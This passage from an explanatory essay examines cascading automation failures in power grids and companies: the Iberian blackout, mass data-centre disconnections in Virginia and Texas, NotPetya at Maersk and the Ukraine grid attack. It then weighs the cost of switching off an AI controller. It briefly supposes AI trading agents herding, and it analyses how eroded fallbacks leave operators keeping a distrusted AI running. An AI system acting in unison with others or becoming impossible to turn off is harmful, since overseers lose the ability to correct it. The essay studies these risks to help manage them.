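| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects around Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |
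| 12:33:29 | Blackout |

Protective equipment disconnected the plants because the voltage was too high, although some of the equipment had the wrong settings. Some of the plants had been holding the voltage down, so each disconnection made the next more likely. Load-shedding relays then cut off customers, as designed, but load shedding is meant for a shortage of power. It reduces the load on the lines, which can push the voltage even higher.

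Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but operators switched them by hand. They had connected about 58% of the reactors' capacity by 12.32 and didn't have time to connect the rest. Once the plants began to disconnect, nobody could have done much, and the outcome depended mostly on decisions people had already made about settings, voltage limits and whether to automate the reactors.

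None of the causes that ENTSO-E lists involves AI, but one resembles the worry about programs that react together. Some plants change their output so abruptly that the effect on voltage is similar to throwing a switch. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) connects such cuts with negative prices. When the price drops below zero, many owners have the same reason to stop producing at the same moment. Darius and colleagues explore similar herding among AI trading agents, but only as a hypothetical scenario.

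Restoring power took about 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to Bayern Innovativ's *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*.

### Data centres that leave together

In northern Virginia, equipment owned by customers acts in unison. On 10 July 2024, a failed part caused a short circuit on a major power line near a large cluster of data centres. Relays cleared the fault in 42 milliseconds. Automatic controls then tried several times to switch the line back on, and each attempt caused another dip in voltage, for a total of six dips in 82 seconds.

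Many of the data centres had equipment that switched the building to backup power after three voltage dips within a minute and kept it there until somebody switched it back. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 MW of demand dropped off the grid at once and stayed off for hours, out of a total loss of about 1,500 MW, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Retrying a line and leaving an unreliable supply are both sensible rules, but combining them caused the problem.

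A much larger loss followed on 22 July 2026. A badly tightened connection overheated and a conductor came loose. Data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected from the grid, and the resulting rise in voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect about a minute later. The total was about 3,800 MW, the largest such event PJM has experienced. The two losses add up to more than that because the figures are preliminary.

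PJM's area control error jumped from −246 MW to +3,928 MW within a minute because its region suddenly had far too much generation. Nobody could have stopped the data centres from disconnecting, but people could still deal with the result. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that PJM's operators turned down power plants and corrected the imbalance within nine minutes, well under the 30 allowed by the rules. Automatic switches and operators brought the voltage down, and the data centres' owners reconnected them within half an hour.

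Texas has had many smaller events. POWER Magazine (2026) summarises a NERC review of 26 that occurred between January 2023 and September 2025. Cryptocurrency mines lost between 17% and 95% of their demand within milliseconds of an ordinary fault.

AI has made these events more serious by increasing the demand for data centres, but fixed rules in the power equipment determined how the data centres responded. According to another article in POWER Magazine, "no individual setting was wrong". The industry copied its designs from one campus to the next, so the buildings react in the same way at the same time. Each owner also has little reason to delay switching to batteries, because switching costs almost nothing, while losing a rack of servers can be very expensive.

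Regulators have responded in stages. NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), an alert of the highest level, set out seven actions for grid companies on 4 May. They include collecting the settings that make data centres disconnect, studying how much demand could disconnect after an ordinary fault, and making sure operators can contact the data centres and give them instructions. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC can't penalise them for not taking the actions themselves.

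FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order of 16 July, went further by requiring NERC to file mandatory standards by 31 December and a plan for more by 1 March 2027. The record loss in Virginia came six days after the order. According to Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026), the draft rules cover sites of at least 50 megawatts that connect at 100 kilovolts or more.

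This first set of standards won't specify how deep a dip a data centre must tolerate before it may disconnect. PJM expects NERC to add that in 2027. PJM filed its own rules on this in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. Texas already has such rules, and *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) reports a proposal to use them as a starting point for the rest of the continent.

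### Could a company still run by hand?

The operators in Virginia still had working computers, but in June 2017 the NotPetya malware disabled computers across the shipping company Maersk and stopped its automated terminal in Rotterdam. Staff took ten days to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. In the meantime, they took bookings by phone and on personal messaging apps and kept records on paper.

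Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said the company's volume fell by only about 20%. The attack still cost it between $250 million and $300 million. Crews could sail the ships and office staff could improvise, but the driverless terminal had no such fallback.

People can sometimes run a power grid by hand when they lose its control systems. In December 2015, intruders took over the control systems of three Ukrainian grid companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. They succeeded because the equipment still had manual switches and the companies had enough people who knew how to use them.

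Neither attack involved AI, but a company that relies on AI should ask the same question. In some cases the answer is clearly no. Alibaba's learned policy sets more than a million stock levels. Reviewing each of them once a day would take more than 2,000 people, assuming each person checked one a minute for eight hours. Alibaba could switch the policy off, but would have to replace it with other software.

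### When the off switch costs too much

Suppose an operator at a refinery thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI controller is about to cause $20 million of damage. The expected loss is:

1% × $20 million = $200,000

The cost of turning off the AI depends on whether the company has kept an alternative. If the only way to stop the AI is to shut down the unit, at a cost of $1 million, it makes financial sense to leave it running. But if the old controller is ready to take over and would waste only $10,000 of steam, the operator should switch at once.

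A company can easily lose its alternatives to a program it relies on. If it hasn't used its old controller for five years, it may stop paying for maintenance, while its operators get out of practice. Each saving looks reasonable but makes switching the program off more expensive. Eventually the company may keep a program it distrusts because it can't afford the alternative.

Other organisations can become dependent too. If a grid company counts on 1 GW from managed batteries and thermostats, it may let an old power station close. It then needs the software that manages them on a cold evening, even though any household can still unplug its own battery. A retailer may also keep its ordering program because its competitors use one and it would lose money without it.

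Managers will accept a very expensive shutdown if the danger seems serious enough. In 2021 Colonial Pipeline shut down its main fuel line for about five days after ransomware hit its office computers, even though petrol stations across the south-eastern United States ran dry. Managers are less likely to order a shutdown over a vague suspicion, which may be all they have when a machine-learning program starts to behave oddly.

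### Old problems and what AI adds

Engineers can fairly reply that complex automation has always produced failures nobody intended, and that they know how to treat many of them. They can make alarm software report its own failures, keep equipment connected through brief dips, stagger its settings so that it doesn't all disconnect at once, and practise operating without the automation. After the 2003 blackout, Congress made grid reliability standards enforceable. Wind and solar plants used to disconnect too easily during small disturbances, much as data centres do now, and in 2019 PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for those plants. ENTSO-E (2026) says that the technology to carry out its recommendations for Spain and Portugal already exists.

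This reply is largely right about the engineering but weaker on timing. NERC published its explanation of the first Virginia event, including the rule about three dips, in January 2025. Eighteen months later, a similar fault caused two and a half times as much demand to disconnect. The remedy was known, but the rules had not kept up with the growth of data centres.

AI could make the remedies harder to apply. NERC's investigators found the three-dip rule by talking to the data centres' owners, who can change the number or remove the rule. A learned controller might disconnect a data centre from the grid after several dips without any written rule. The owner would have to discover this by testing, and might have to test again after each retraining.

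Copying could also become a bigger problem, because sites that run the same trained model share its hidden mistakes. Conventional settings can spread the same way, as they did at the data centres, but an engineer can compare two settings on paper. Two neural networks can look completely different and still fail together, so buying from two suppliers doesn't guarantee protection.

AI also automates work that used to need human judgement, such as planning how to reroute power or deciding what to order. The people who improvised at Maersk had done those jobs before. A company that hands this work to AI may have fewer people with that experience in ten years.

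These are reasons to expect trouble, but so far none comes from an AI failure, since conventional software and fixed rules were enough to cause the events in Ohio, Spain, Virginia and Texas. AI may also help, because better forecasts could warn operators about rising voltage sooner, and even in RAND's model a few players with more options made the grid work much better. A grid company could get some of that benefit at less risk by simulating many copies of a controller together before approving it, and by limiting how much of a region's equipment may run the same version.
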